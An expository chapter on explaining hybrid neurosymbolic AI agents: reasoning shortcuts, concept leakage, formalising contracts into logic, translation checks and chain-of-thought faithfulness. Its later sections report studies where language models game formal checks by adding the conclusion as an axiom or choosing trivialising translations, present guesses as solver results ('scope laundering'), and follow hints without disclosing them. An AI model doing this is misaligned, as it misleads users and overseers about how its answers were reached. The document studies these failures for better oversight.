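Much of the research on shortcuts uses handwritten digits, which are easy to check. In the usual task, a network reads the digits in two images, a rule adds them, and training supplies only the correct sum. Suppose there are just two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

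More data can help here, unlike in the driving case, because these two examples cover very few pairs of digits. Adding the example 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read 5 correctly. The sum 4 + 5 = 9 then fixes the reading of 4, and a further example, 5 + 3 = 8, fixes the reading of 3 and therefore of 2.

Marra and colleagues describe a version with even less supervision. The network receives three unlabeled images, and training requires only that the numbers it assigns to the first two add up to the number it assigns to the third. It can satisfy this rule by assigning 0 to every image, because 0 + 0 = 0.

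### How poor the concepts can be

Tests on benchmarks suggest the problem goes beyond constructed examples. In 2023 Marconato and colleagues reported that shortcuts arise even when the data set is large and unbiased. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured the concepts that several neurosymbolic systems had learned. One was DeepProbLog, which feeds a network's outputs into probabilistic logic. On a digit-sum task that includes only some pairs of digits, it identified 8% of the digits correctly, no better than guessing. It also used only about a third of the available concept values, so it read many different digits as the same one.

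On the other tasks, the comparison uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most instances of a concept with few false alarms. DeepProbLog scored 0.25 on a task with coloured shapes and 0.08 on a set of real driving images, where the concepts are reasons for the car's actions.

A low concept score is a sign of a shortcut only if the network's final labels are right. Otherwise the network may have learned the task badly. Andolfi and Giunchiglia found that improving the concepts on the coloured shapes also significantly improved the final labels, so some of the original errors came from learning the task badly.

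The most reliable way to find a shortcut is to have people label the concepts in a sample of inputs and compare their labels with the network's. The sample should include combinations that would expose a confusion, such as a pedestrian at a green light. Counting the distinct concepts the network uses is quicker. It would catch a network that reads everything as 0, but not one that swaps 0 and 1.

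Developers can also look for shortcuts without labelling any concepts. They can train several networks on the same task until all of them predict its labels accurately, then compare the concepts the networks learned. If the concepts differ, the labels did not determine what they mean, but matching concepts do not rule out a shortcut because all the networks may have learned the same one. Developers can also analyse the task before training. A program called countrss estimates the number of possible shortcuts from the rules and the combinations of concepts in the data.

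### Remedies and what they cost

#### Labelling concepts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts and train on those labels too. This can be expensive, and it gives complete protection only if the labels cover every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations correctly and still take a shortcut on the rest. The driving data set has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which allow more than two million combinations, although many would never occur on a real road.

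Labelling a few concepts may achieve little. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia supplied labels for every 4 and 9 in the digit task, DeepProbLog's F1 score for concepts was only 0.01. Adding a term that encouraged the network to spread its outputs over all the digits raised the score to 0.96. With another neurosymbolic method, the labels and the added term together reached 0.31, so a remedy that works on one system may not work on another.

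#### Prototypes

Prototypes make better use of a small number of labels. The network maps each image to a point in a high-dimensional space, and a concept's prototype is the average position of its labelled examples. The closer a new image is to a prototype, the more probable that concept becomes. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method, the probability is proportional to exp(−‖z − m‖²), where z is the image's position and m is the prototype. Training then has to satisfy the rules while accounting for how much each image resembles the labelled examples.

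With one labelled image per digit, this method raised DeepProbLog's concept score on the digit task from 0.04 to 0.96. Part of the gain came from the labels themselves. An ordinary network pretrained on the same images and more than 150 altered copies of them scored 0.55. On the coloured shapes, the prototypes and the ordinary pretraining scored about the same, at 0.94 and 0.91.

The driving results were much weaker. With 126 labelled images, the concept score doubled from 0.08 to 0.16, but the reported spread was 0.15, and the concepts are still too unreliable to explain anything to a passenger. The method may have done worse here because the theory behind prototypes assumes that images of the same concept form a distinct cluster. Handwritten digits come close to this, but a street scene contains many concepts at once.

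The method also depends on having an example of nearly every concept. On the coloured shapes, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no example, and to 0.42 when two had none.

More data does not necessarily solve the problem. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also trained a standard DeepProbLog system on the labelled driving images plus increasing numbers of driving images without concept labels. Its concepts became much worse as the unlabelled share grew, while the prototype version remained stable.

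#### Changing the rules

Shortcuts often come from symmetry. The rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" treats its two concepts the same way, so swapping them does not change the result. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) studies such symmetries with an example in which four outputs must stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, each used once. The first and fourth outputs must add up to 3, and so must the second and third, which allows eight assignments.

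Adding the rule that the second output is 1 leaves two assignments, because the third output must then be 2 but the first and fourth can still be swapped. (Takemura and colleagues report four, which is correct only if two outputs may stand for the same digit.) Fixing the first output as well leaves only the intended assignment. Each added rule amounts to a concept label, because someone has to know what the output is supposed to mean to write it.

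Takemura and colleagues prove that rules can determine the concepts only if swapping two concept values never turns one valid assignment into another. This condition is not sufficient, because moving three or more values in a cycle may also satisfy every rule. They therefore provide a program that searches for unintended assignments, and another that adds constraints until none is left. The search will find an unintended assignment if one exists, but the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large set of rules.

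Sometimes a new rule breaks a symmetry without labelling anything. For the car, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding that a light cannot be red and green at once. If the network outputs "red light" for a pedestrian who crosses at green, it now violates this rule, provided that the training data contain such a scene and the network recognises green lights correctly. This remedy is not always available, since no rule added to the digit task can change how addition works.

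Training on several tasks that share the same concepts has a similar effect. A network trained on both the ordinary driving rule and the emergency rule would have four possible mappings instead of 27. Three of the four are still shortcuts, which all detect pedestrians correctly but can be wrong about the light when a pedestrian is present.

For the two sums above, Marconato and colleagues point out that a second task asking which digit is larger rules out the original shortcut but permits a new one. They recommend asking for the product instead. Contrary to their claim, this does not leave only the intended reading when those two sums are the only examples, because a network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20.

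#### Training without extra labels

Other methods add a term to the training objective that needs no human labels. One requires the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts, which is impossible if it reads every digit as 0. Another requires slightly altered copies of an image to produce the same concepts, and different images to produce different ones. Both discourage the network from merging concepts, but a network that consistently swaps two digits can satisfy either requirement. Reconstruction is also impractical for street scenes, where the concepts describe only a small part of the picture. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's digit experiments, DeepProbLog had a concept score of 0.07 with reconstruction alone.

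#### Reporting uncertainty about concepts

If a shortcut can't be removed, a system can at least flag which concepts it may have got wrong. Neurosymbolic systems usually don't. Marconato and colleagues report that these systems tend to assign very high confidence even to concepts with the wrong meaning.

A method called bears trains a group of networks, usually five to ten, and encourages them to learn different concepts that give the same correct labels. One network might output "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, while another outputs "pedestrian" for both. The system averages their outputs, so it is confident about green lights, where all the networks give the same output, but uncertain about red lights and pedestrians. In experiments, bears improved awareness of shortcuts more than other ways of estimating uncertainty did.

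A single network often cannot express this kind of uncertainty, because many designs give each concept its own independent probability. In the task about whether two digits differ, suppose the input is a 1 followed by a 0. The labels don't identify which digit is which, so the network should put half its probability on (1, 0) and half on (0, 1). With independent probabilities, the closest it can get is to give each digit a one-half probability of being 1. But that also puts a quarter of the probability on (1, 1), which leads to the wrong label, so training pushes the network towards a confident choice. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids the problem by filling in the concepts over several steps. It needs only one network and matches or improves on bears in tests of calibration.

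These warnings concern the explanation more than the decision. If a car's system is uncertain whether it has detected a red light or a pedestrian, stopping is still correct. In the bank, high uncertainty about "income not verified" would be a reason for the loan officer not to repeat that explanation to the applicant, but the refusal could still be right. Developers can also use the uncertainty to decide which concepts to label next, and with bears this required fewer labels than standard selection methods.

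### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Concept bottleneck models are designed to prevent this problem. People choose a list of concepts and label them in the training data, and the model must predict from its scores for those concepts. The last step is usually a learned layer instead of written rules, so not every such model is a hybrid agent, but the named concepts are used the same way in an explanation. Marra and colleagues note that the approach depends on a suitable list of concepts and typically gives up the ability to learn from final labels alone, an advertised benefit of neurosymbolic systems.

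Even accurate concepts can carry information beyond what their names describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the bank's model gives "income verified" a score of 0.97 for salaried applicants with good payslips and 0.93 for self-employed applicants whose papers are equally good. Both scores round to yes, so the concept is perfectly accurate when judged as yes or no. But the last layer can learn to approve at 0.97 and refuse at 0.93. The decision then depends on whether the applicant is self-employed, and an explanation that lists the concepts will not show this.

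Leakage is therefore harder to find than a shortcut. Comparing the network's concepts with human labels reveals that the network counts pedestrians as red lights, but it would reveal nothing wrong with "income verified". The bank could pass only a yes or a no to the last layer, which would remove the difference between 0.97 and 0.93, but also legitimate information about how certain the network is. With many concepts, an unusual combination of yeses and noes could still encode other information.

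Written rules allow less leakage than a learned layer, because nobody would write a rule that refuses applicants with a score of 0.93 and approves those with 0.97. But if the rules calculate with probabilities, small differences in the scores can still affect the result.

### Correcting a concept by hand

As with the loan agent, a person can change a concept in a bottleneck model and see what happens to the decision. This mostly tests the step after the concepts, rather than whether the concepts mean what they should. In the driving example, if a person corrected every concept, the car would always make the right decision because the rules are right, even if the network's own concepts were random.

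Correcting only some of the concepts can make the decision worse. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing at a green light, and the car stops because the network outputs "red light" but not "pedestrian". An observer notices that there is no red light and removes that concept. The correction is accurate, but the remaining concepts no longer trigger a rule to stop, so the car drives on. To keep the car stopped, the observer would also have to add "pedestrian".

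Correction can reveal some cases of leakage. If the bank's model scores "income verified" at 0.93 and the officer sets it to 1, she is only confirming the model's prediction, so the decision should stay the same. If the refusal turns into an approval, the score must have affected the decision in a way its name doesn't explain. An unchanged decision proves less, since the same information might also leak through another concept.

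### Concepts from pretrained models

Concepts can also come from a vision-language model, which has already learned to connect images with text. In label-free concept bottleneck models, pretrained models propose the concepts and link them to images, so nobody has to label the concepts by hand. If the developers leave the pretrained detector unchanged, training on driving decisions can't make its "pedestrian" concept respond to red lights instead. Fine-tuning the detector on those decisions would make that possible again.

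The symbols' meanings now depend on what the pretrained model learned. Marra and colleagues expect these systems to inherit mismatches in meaning along with useful knowledge. Marconato and colleagues warn that labels from such models can add a lot of noise, because the models can get even basic concepts wrong.

A pretrained model's general knowledge also isn't enough to apply concepts that an organisation has defined itself. The model may recognise a payslip, but whether three payslips and a bank statement count as "income verified" depends on the bank's policy. To check whether the model applies that policy, the bank's staff still need to label a sample of applications.

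## Translating language into logic and results back into words

A pretrained language model can supply a hybrid agent with single concepts, and it can also translate language into whole logical formulas, which researchers call formalisation. A solver then works on the formulas, and this is the only step that comes with a guarantee. Afterwards, a language model often also puts the result into a sentence for the user, which is called narration.

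### A valid proof about the wrong clause

Suppose a contract contains this clause:

> The Supplier may share Client Data with a subcontractor if the Client consents in writing.

The Client has agreed by phone that the Supplier can share data with a subcontractor called Acme. A manager at the Supplier asks the agent whether the contract allows it. The language model writes the clause as

∀x (Consents(x) → MayShare(x)),

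which means that for every subcontractor x, if the Client consents to x, the Supplier may share data with x. It also writes the fact Consents(Acme). From these two formulas, the solver proves MayShare(Acme) by contradiction. The proof is valid, and no amount of checking will find a fault in it. But the model dropped the words "in writing", so the proof is about a different clause.

A faithful translation would be

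∀x (ConsentsInWriting(x) → MayShare(x)),

together with the fact ¬ConsentsInWriting(Acme). These statements can all be true if the Supplier may share data with Acme, and also if it may not. The clause covers what happens when there is written consent and leaves open what happens when there isn't, so the solver can prove neither answer.

The last step can go wrong even when the first two are right. If the language model writes that "the contract does not let you share data with Acme", most managers will think the contract forbids it, but the solver did not find that. "This clause does not settle whether you may share data with Acme" would be accurate.

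A lawyer might object that the clause obviously does forbid it, because people read "if" in a clause like this as "only if". The model could add that assumption as a second formula, MayShare(x) → ConsentsInWriting(x), and the solver would then prove the ban. But the solver can't determine whether the assumption belongs there, because that depends on how contracts should be read.

### What strictly follows from a contract

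In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested agents of this kind on real non-disclosure agreements. They started from ContractNLI, a public data set that pairs passages from 607 agreements with claims about them. Its labels reflect how a reader would interpret each passage, so Wang and colleagues relabelled examples by strict logic. A passage P entails a claim H if P and ¬H cannot both be true, and contradicts it if P and H cannot both be true. Otherwise, the label is neutral.

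The relabelling changed 109 labels, 89 of them from entailed or contradicted to neutral. Many sound legal inferences depend on something the passage does not state. For example, one passage lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. It does not strictly follow that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure.

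Some of the strict labels are debatable. For example, one passage covers all information disclosed, "regardless of the way or form". Wang and colleagues label the claim that confidential information may include spoken information as neutral, though many readers would say this wording covers speech. Their two annotators agreed on 81% of examples and disagreed mainly about whether a claim was entailed or neutral. A logician settled the disagreements.

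The size of the data set is unclear. Wang and colleagues describe relabelling 400 examples, but their table of final labels adds up to 500. They then added slightly altered claims that supply a missing assumption, bringing the total to 610. They do not say which set they used to measure accuracy. Their baseline of 48%, for a program that always answers "neutral", fits the set of 610, but the smallest reported error rates correspond to one example in about 550.

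### Accuracy with and without the solver

Five language models labelled the examples in several ways. In the simplest, the model read the English and chose a label. In another, it translated the passage and the claim into logic, then predicted the label a solver would give, without running one. In a third, the model wrote code from its translation, and a widely used solver called Z3 ran it. If the code failed, the model had up to three attempts to fix it.

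| Model | English only | Model reasons over the logic | Z3 runs the logic | Code still unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that adding formal structure improves accuracy. Their figures support this for Claude, Qwen and Llama, but DeepSeek and GPT-OSS were more accurate with the English alone.

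Every model scored lower with the solver than when it reasoned over the logic itself, but part of the gap comes from broken code. DeepSeek's score appears to count unusable code as a wrong answer. When its code worked, DeepSeek was right about 59% of the time, much closer to 64.2%.

All of Claude's final code was usable, but its figures conflict. Its accuracy with Z3 was 74.5%, so 25.5% of the labels were wrong, yet a separate breakdown of its mistakes adds up to only 12.0%. If the breakdown is right, the solver version was about 88% accurate and beat the version without a solver. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the Claude comparison is weak evidence for or against using a solver.

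A model can still be more accurate without the solver by inferring what the formulas leave out, but this makes its answer less faithful to them. Suppose the passage mentions the "Recipient", the claim mentions the "Receiving Party", and the model turns these into two unrelated symbols. The solver, Z3, finds no connection between them and returns "neutral". A language model reading the same formulas can tell from the names that the two are the same party, so it correctly answers "entailed". But that answer doesn't follow from the formulas, so anyone who takes them as the explanation is misled about where it came from. Z3's answer is wrong but does follow from the formulas, so an auditor can read them, find the missing link and add it.

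Using the solver also changes which mistakes an agent makes. When GPT-OSS worked from the English alone, it labelled 17.4% of all examples as entailed when they were really neutral, and 6.5% as neutral when they were really entailed. With Z3, these figures were 8.2% and 18.1%. For a manager who wants to know what a contract guarantees, the solver version is probably safer because it reports fewer false guarantees, though it also misses more real ones.

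### Formal results that no solver produced

When a model reasons over the logic itself instead of running it in a solver, it can present a guess as a formal result. Wang and colleagues call it "scope laundering" when the model reports that a claim is entailed or contradicted but Z3 returns neutral for the same formulas. In the Acme example, the model might write the faithful formulas, assume the lawyer's "only if" without writing it down, and report that the logic rules out sharing. The user would see correct formulas next to a definite answer and have no reason to suspect that the answer doesn't follow from them.

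All five models did this, at rates from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% without the inputs that Z3 could not use. Models also made the opposite mistake, missing an entailment or contradiction between a passage and a claim that Z3 had correctly found. This was much rarer, at 0.7% for GPT-OSS and 4.4% for Claude.

Even if a model's answer matches the Z3 solver's, the model may have guessed rather than worked through the logic. The practical remedy is to have ordinary software run the solver and record the result, so that the model cannot substitute its own.

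Some systems use formal rules without running them. In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) describe a financial assistant built at Amazon Web Services. They use Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Amazon's Bedrock service, to translate accounting rules and securities regulations into a solver's language. The assistant receives these rules in its prompt as guidance, but no solver checks its answers against them. It reached 94.7% factual correctness on financial questions, compared with 52.4% for a system that only retrieved documents. Akinfaderin and Subramanian attribute 4.3 percentage points of the gain to the rules.

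That is a useful improvement, but the 94.7% measures how often the assistant gets its facts right. A company that wants to rely on formal checking needs to know the checker's soundness, which is how often the answers it declares valid are valid under the policy as people wrote it. The 94.7% doesn't measure soundness because the assistant's answers never went through such a check.

### Whether models bend the translation to get a proof

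A model that writes both the formulas and the proof could cheat by choosing formulas that make the proof easy. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems, each with several premises in English and a conclusion. The models had to write the premises as axioms, which are statements that a proof may assume, and then write a proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean would accept a proof that assumed the conclusion as an axiom.

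When the models translated and proved in one pass, Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating. In the basic version of the task, 94 to 98% of the definite answers were correct, and the models answered "uncertain" when they could not find a proof. Kim and colleagues also told the models to prove "true" in one run and "false" in another. A faithful translation should allow a proof of at most one, unless the premises contradict each other. When told to prove the wrong answer, the models usually reported failure.

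A hint that a literal translation might not be enough raised the share of wrong answers that came from an unfaithful translation, from 12 of 75 without the hint to 17 of 49 with it. These numbers are small. Correct answers can also rest on bad translations, but Kim and colleagues checked only a sample of them.

Many systems separate translation from proof, but this does not always stop a model from changing the axioms during the proof. Kim and colleagues also tested this approach, having the model first write the axioms and then, in a second call, prove the conclusion without changing them. Accuracy fell from 70–87% to 59–76%. GPT-5 added axioms despite the instruction in 107 of 909 attempts, typically after its first attempts at a proof had failed. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself.

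DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms at the second stage, but it could make the problem easier at the first. In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proper proof needs the linking rule that whoever wins the most medals in the place where an event is held wins the most at that event. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not prove the conclusion and added it as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as "the United States won the most medals at the last Olympics", which is already the conclusion. Its written reasoning included the remark that this reading would make the theorem trivial.

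A program can easily catch GPT-5's additions by comparing the axioms before and after the proof, but this comparison can't detect DeepSeek-R1's kind of error. Kim and colleagues used another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to judge whether the translations were faithful. It missed this error and another in which DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of its verdicts by hand, they found that it had overlooked six errors and rejected some correct translations.

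### Checking a translation by translating it back

One way to check a formula is to translate it back into English, translate that English into logic again and see whether the two formulas match. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. For a rule x, the language model produces

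y = T₁(x), then x′ = T₂(y), then y′ = T₃(x′),

where T₁ and T₃ translate English into logic and T₂ translates logic into English. The model makes each translation in a separate call with no memory of the others. A solver then checks whether y and y′ are logically equivalent. Nobody has to supply a correct formula for comparison, which is the main attraction, since most legal texts don't have one.

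The check can miss errors in the first translation. In the Acme example, the faulty formula Consents(x) → MayShare(x) is translated back into words as "the Supplier may share Client Data with a subcontractor if the Client consents". Translating this sentence into logic gives the same formula, so the check passes, even though the first translation dropped "in writing". The original rule is not used after the first translation, so if the second and third translations were perfect, y′ would match y no matter how bad the first was.

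The check can still be informative, probably because a model that has trouble translating a rule once is likely to have trouble with it again. Amrollahi and colleagues looked for evidence of this by having a smaller language model compare the original English with the back-translated English. Before any repairs, the smaller model classified the two as contradictory or unrelated for 15.1% of the rules that passed the check and 24.1% of those that failed.

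One author also judged 25 formulas by hand without seeing whether they had passed the check. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that failed, eight were faithful and three had minor errors. So the check flagged three of the four flawed formulas, but most of the formulas it flagged were faithful. The sample is too small to give reliable rates.

When a rule fails, the system uses a language model to find which of the three translations first lost meaning, then repairs that one and redoes any later steps. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of traffic rules that passed rose from 44.7% to 85.3%. With GPT-5.2, it rose from 61.3% to 82.7%, but starting from scratch did slightly better, at 84.7%. GPT-5.2 traced the failure to the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses, largely because the prompt told it to examine that one first. When Claude made the diagnoses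 for GPT-5.2's translations, the share that passed rose to 90.7%.

These figures do not mean that 85 or 90% of the formulas are faithful. Claude identified the third translation as the source of the error in 55% of its diagnoses of traffic rules. Repairing that translation changes only y′, which exists only for the check, and leaves the formula the agent would use unchanged. About 16% of the rules that passed still showed signs of changed meaning in the English comparison.

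### Checks that use the original sentence

A check can catch a dropped condition more reliably if it compares the formula with the original sentence. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) does this with a large hand-built grammar of English, which produces the sentence's possible logical readings without a language model. A solver then tests whether the formula being checked is equivalent to any of these readings. For example, "Every student read a book" could mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book, not necessarily the same one, and the program accepts either reading.

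Clark and Katz tested the program on 2,000 pairs of long sentences and formulas. Half of the formulas were correct, and the other half each contained one deliberate error. The program classified all 2,000 correctly. The best language-model judge accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the faulty ones. Round-trip checking accepted just 0.9% of the correct formulas. The judges and translators were small open models, so the result does not show how round-trip checking would do with stronger models.

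The program leaves a case undecided if the sentence is too complicated or the search runs out of time. An agent that answers only when the program has certified every premise therefore answers far fewer questions. On three standard sets of reasoning problems, the agent was right every time it answered, but it answered only 25.5%, 56.7% and 70.2% of the questions. These problems are mostly in simple artificial English. A long contract sentence with many cross-references would be harder, and each new subject area needs its own conventions for naming things.

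Certification also shows only that a formula is one permissible reading of a sentence, which may not be the one the writer intended. For example, the grammar allows "some A is not B" to mean that no A is B, though few speakers would mean that. Certification would not settle the argument about "only if" in the Acme clause.

Another method is to generate many translations and discard those that are clearly wrong, since models can translate the same sentence differently from one run to the next. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, one model translated "someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a claim about at least one person in one run and about everybody in another. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write several plans for translating a multiple-choice problem and then a program for each plan. It discards any program for which the solver finds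 no possible answer or more than one, and takes a vote among the rest. With this method, GPT-4 reached 78.4% accuracy on questions from the American law school admission test, compared with 53.3% for the best earlier method of the same kind.

The filter depends on knowing that exactly one answer is right. A contract itself may leave a question open, so an agent can't discard a translation for failing to settle it. Voting among translations doesn't help if most of them drop the same two words.

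Wang and colleagues suggest consulting a lawyer when interpretation matters. When the result is neutral, the solver would look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would make it definite. For the Acme clause, it could present the assumption that the Supplier may share data *only* with written consent, and the lawyer would accept or reject it. This is much less work than reviewing a full set of formulas. They have not built this feature yet, and it would help only if the formulas already contain what the contract states. If the translation dropped "in writing", the solver would return a definite answer and nobody would consult the lawyer.

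### Putting the result into words

The simplest way to put a result into words is with a template, a fixed sentence with gaps that a program fills from the trace. *Neuro-Symbolic Manipulation Understanding with Enriched Semantic Event Chains* (Ziaeetabar, 2026) describes a system that watches videos of people handling objects and records which things touch and how they move. It uses these records to identify the current action and predict the next one. Its trace lists the events that supported each conclusion, which a simple template could present as "The action is [action] because [object 1] touched [object 2]."

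The contract agent needs only a few templates for its verdict:

- "This clause guarantees that [claim]."
- "This clause rules out that [claim]."
- "This clause does not settle whether [claim]."

A program picks one of three fixed sentences according to the solver's result, so the agent can't report an open question as a ban. A person can check all three before the agent is deployed. Free text from a language model can vary each time, so checking one answer proves little about the next.

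The text that fills the gaps matters too. If the program copies the claim from the manager's question, the sentence will match what he asked even when the formula doesn't. If it builds the sentence from the formula, he will read that the Supplier may share data with Acme "because the Client consents", and he may notice that the contract requires written consent. A language model that sees both the clause and the proof might write "because the Client consented in writing". This would read better, but it is false and would hide the translation error from the one person able to catch it.

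Text generated from templates can be stiff and repetitive, and it uses whatever names the formulas contain, so a badly named symbol produces a misleading sentence. A long proof becomes a long list of sentences unless another method first selects the steps that matter. A template-based system also can't answer a follow-up question that its designer did not expect, such as whether an email counts as writing.

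Round-trip checking offers some evidence about how well language models put formulas into words, because its second step turns a formula into English. Claude attributed 21% of the failures it diagnosed in its own translations of traffic rules to this step, and 8% of those in its translations of hunting and fishing rules. These are shares of the failures, so they don't measure how often a model misstates a formula. The diagnoses are also uncertain. A person who examined 11 failures agreed with the system about the faulty step in seven.

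The model had particular difficulty with exceptions, which are rules that lift a duty under certain conditions. It tended to restate them as positive rules, which led the next translation to encode the opposite meaning. A contract agent could make the same mistake with a clause under which the Supplier need not ask for consent in an emergency. The model's English was also often wordier than the original law because it repeated the names of the symbols, which is clumsy but keeps the sentence close to the formula.

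A model's final answer can also differ from its proof. In the medal problem, Lean accepted GPT-5's proof, but GPT-5 identified the axiom it had added as illegitimate and so reported "uncertain". In the problem about Max's design, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning reached "uncertain", but it reported "true", and the correct answer was "false". A program that copied the checker's result into a template would not have prevented either error in the logic, and in the medal problem it would have removed GPT-5's warning.

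An agent can combine the two methods by using a template to state the verdict and the assumptions behind it, and a language model to give background and answer follow-up questions. The agent would then tell the manager in a fixed sentence that the clause does not settle the matter, and explain more freely what written consent usually involves. It should show him which part came from the solver, since the explanation has no proof behind it.

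## Explaining a whole decision across both parts

In the contract example, the language model only translated, and a solver produced the verdict. In many other hybrid agents, the learned component makes the judgement itself, so no proof explains it. In the drug-manufacturing example, suppose an inspector finds a contaminant in a delivery of raw material and the language model classifies the problem as "critical". A quality manager who wants to know why can examine how much each piece of evidence influenced the answer, the reasoning the model wrote, or the activity inside the network.

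### Which evidence influenced the answer

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for how much it influenced the output. It might give the sentence about the contaminant 0.6, a similar past case 0.3 and everything else 0.1. Some methods, such as LIME, change parts of the input and measure how the output changes. Others use the network's gradients to calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each part.

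The manager can test these numbers by deleting evidence, but the result depends on what she deletes. Suppose the contaminant sentence and the past case are each enough on their own to produce "critical". If she deletes only the contaminant sentence, the answer stays the same, so the sentence seems not to matter. If she deletes everything else, the answer also stays the same, so the sentence seems to explain everything. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists both tests among several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent. Another measure checks whether the numbers φᵢ add up to the difference between the output for the actual input x and the output for a baseline input x′:

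Σφᵢ ≈ f(x) − f(x′).

Some methods pass this test by design, which says little about whether any single number is right.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. Its scores must predict what happens when someone changes the input, and training must have prepared the model for inputs changed in that way. Gradient methods fail the first condition because they estimate the effect of tiny changes, and deleting a whole sentence is a large one. Methods that delete text fail the second, since a model trained on complete reports may respond oddly to one with text missing. Training the model on partly masked inputs would help, but a factory that rents a commercial model can't do that.

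Readers can also easily mistake evidence that supports an answer for evidence that influenced it. A model might call the problem critical because of something it learned in training, even if the inspection report contains a sentence that supports the answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) therefore tests both whether the selected sentences change the output and whether they match it in meaning.

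If the model reasons in writing before it answers, evidence can also influence the answer through the intermediate sentences. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces this influence. On two sets of questions, its method beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. However, the comparisons alter the input, so they share the problem of unfamiliar inputs. A method can also outperform others and still be inaccurate.

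Even a perfect attribution would leave much unexplained. The manager cannot tell from a score of 0.6 for the contaminant sentence whether the model treated the contaminant as toxic or merely as a breach of procedure.

### The reasoning that the model wrote

A model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, looks much more like the explanation she wants, but it can leave out what changed the answer. *CRoS* (2026) gives an example in which seven models correctly answer 1 to a number-sequence problem. When given a hint that the answer is 0, all seven switch to 0, and most justify it without mentioning the hint. A model trained with the paper's method does mention it.

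In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and examining the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

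Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, most of them newer. The hints all pointed to a wrong answer. One was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was a claim that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

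DeepSeek-R1 was in both tests, and its rate of acknowledging hints rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model, so the rise does not show that models have become more open.

How often a model is found to acknowledge a hint depends heavily on the judge. For the professor hint, Claude Sonnet 4 found acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, while a classifier that began with a keyword search found it in 97.3%. The keyword search counts any mention of what the professor believes, whereas Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The two can differ because a model can mention the professor, claim to work out the answer independently, and still give the professor's answer.

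Tests with wrong hints may also overstate how much models disclose in ordinary use, where most of the information they receive is right. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Every Claude model was more faithful after following a wrong hint than after following a right one, and the other models showed the same pattern. The developers of many of the newest models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and all the GPT and Gemini models, provide only a summary of the reasoning, which might omit a hint that the full text mentions.

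Most users see even less than that. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, including the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found almost no cases where the answer acknowledged a hint but the reasoning did not. Whatever the cause, a manager who reads only the final answer will miss influences that appear only in the reasoning.

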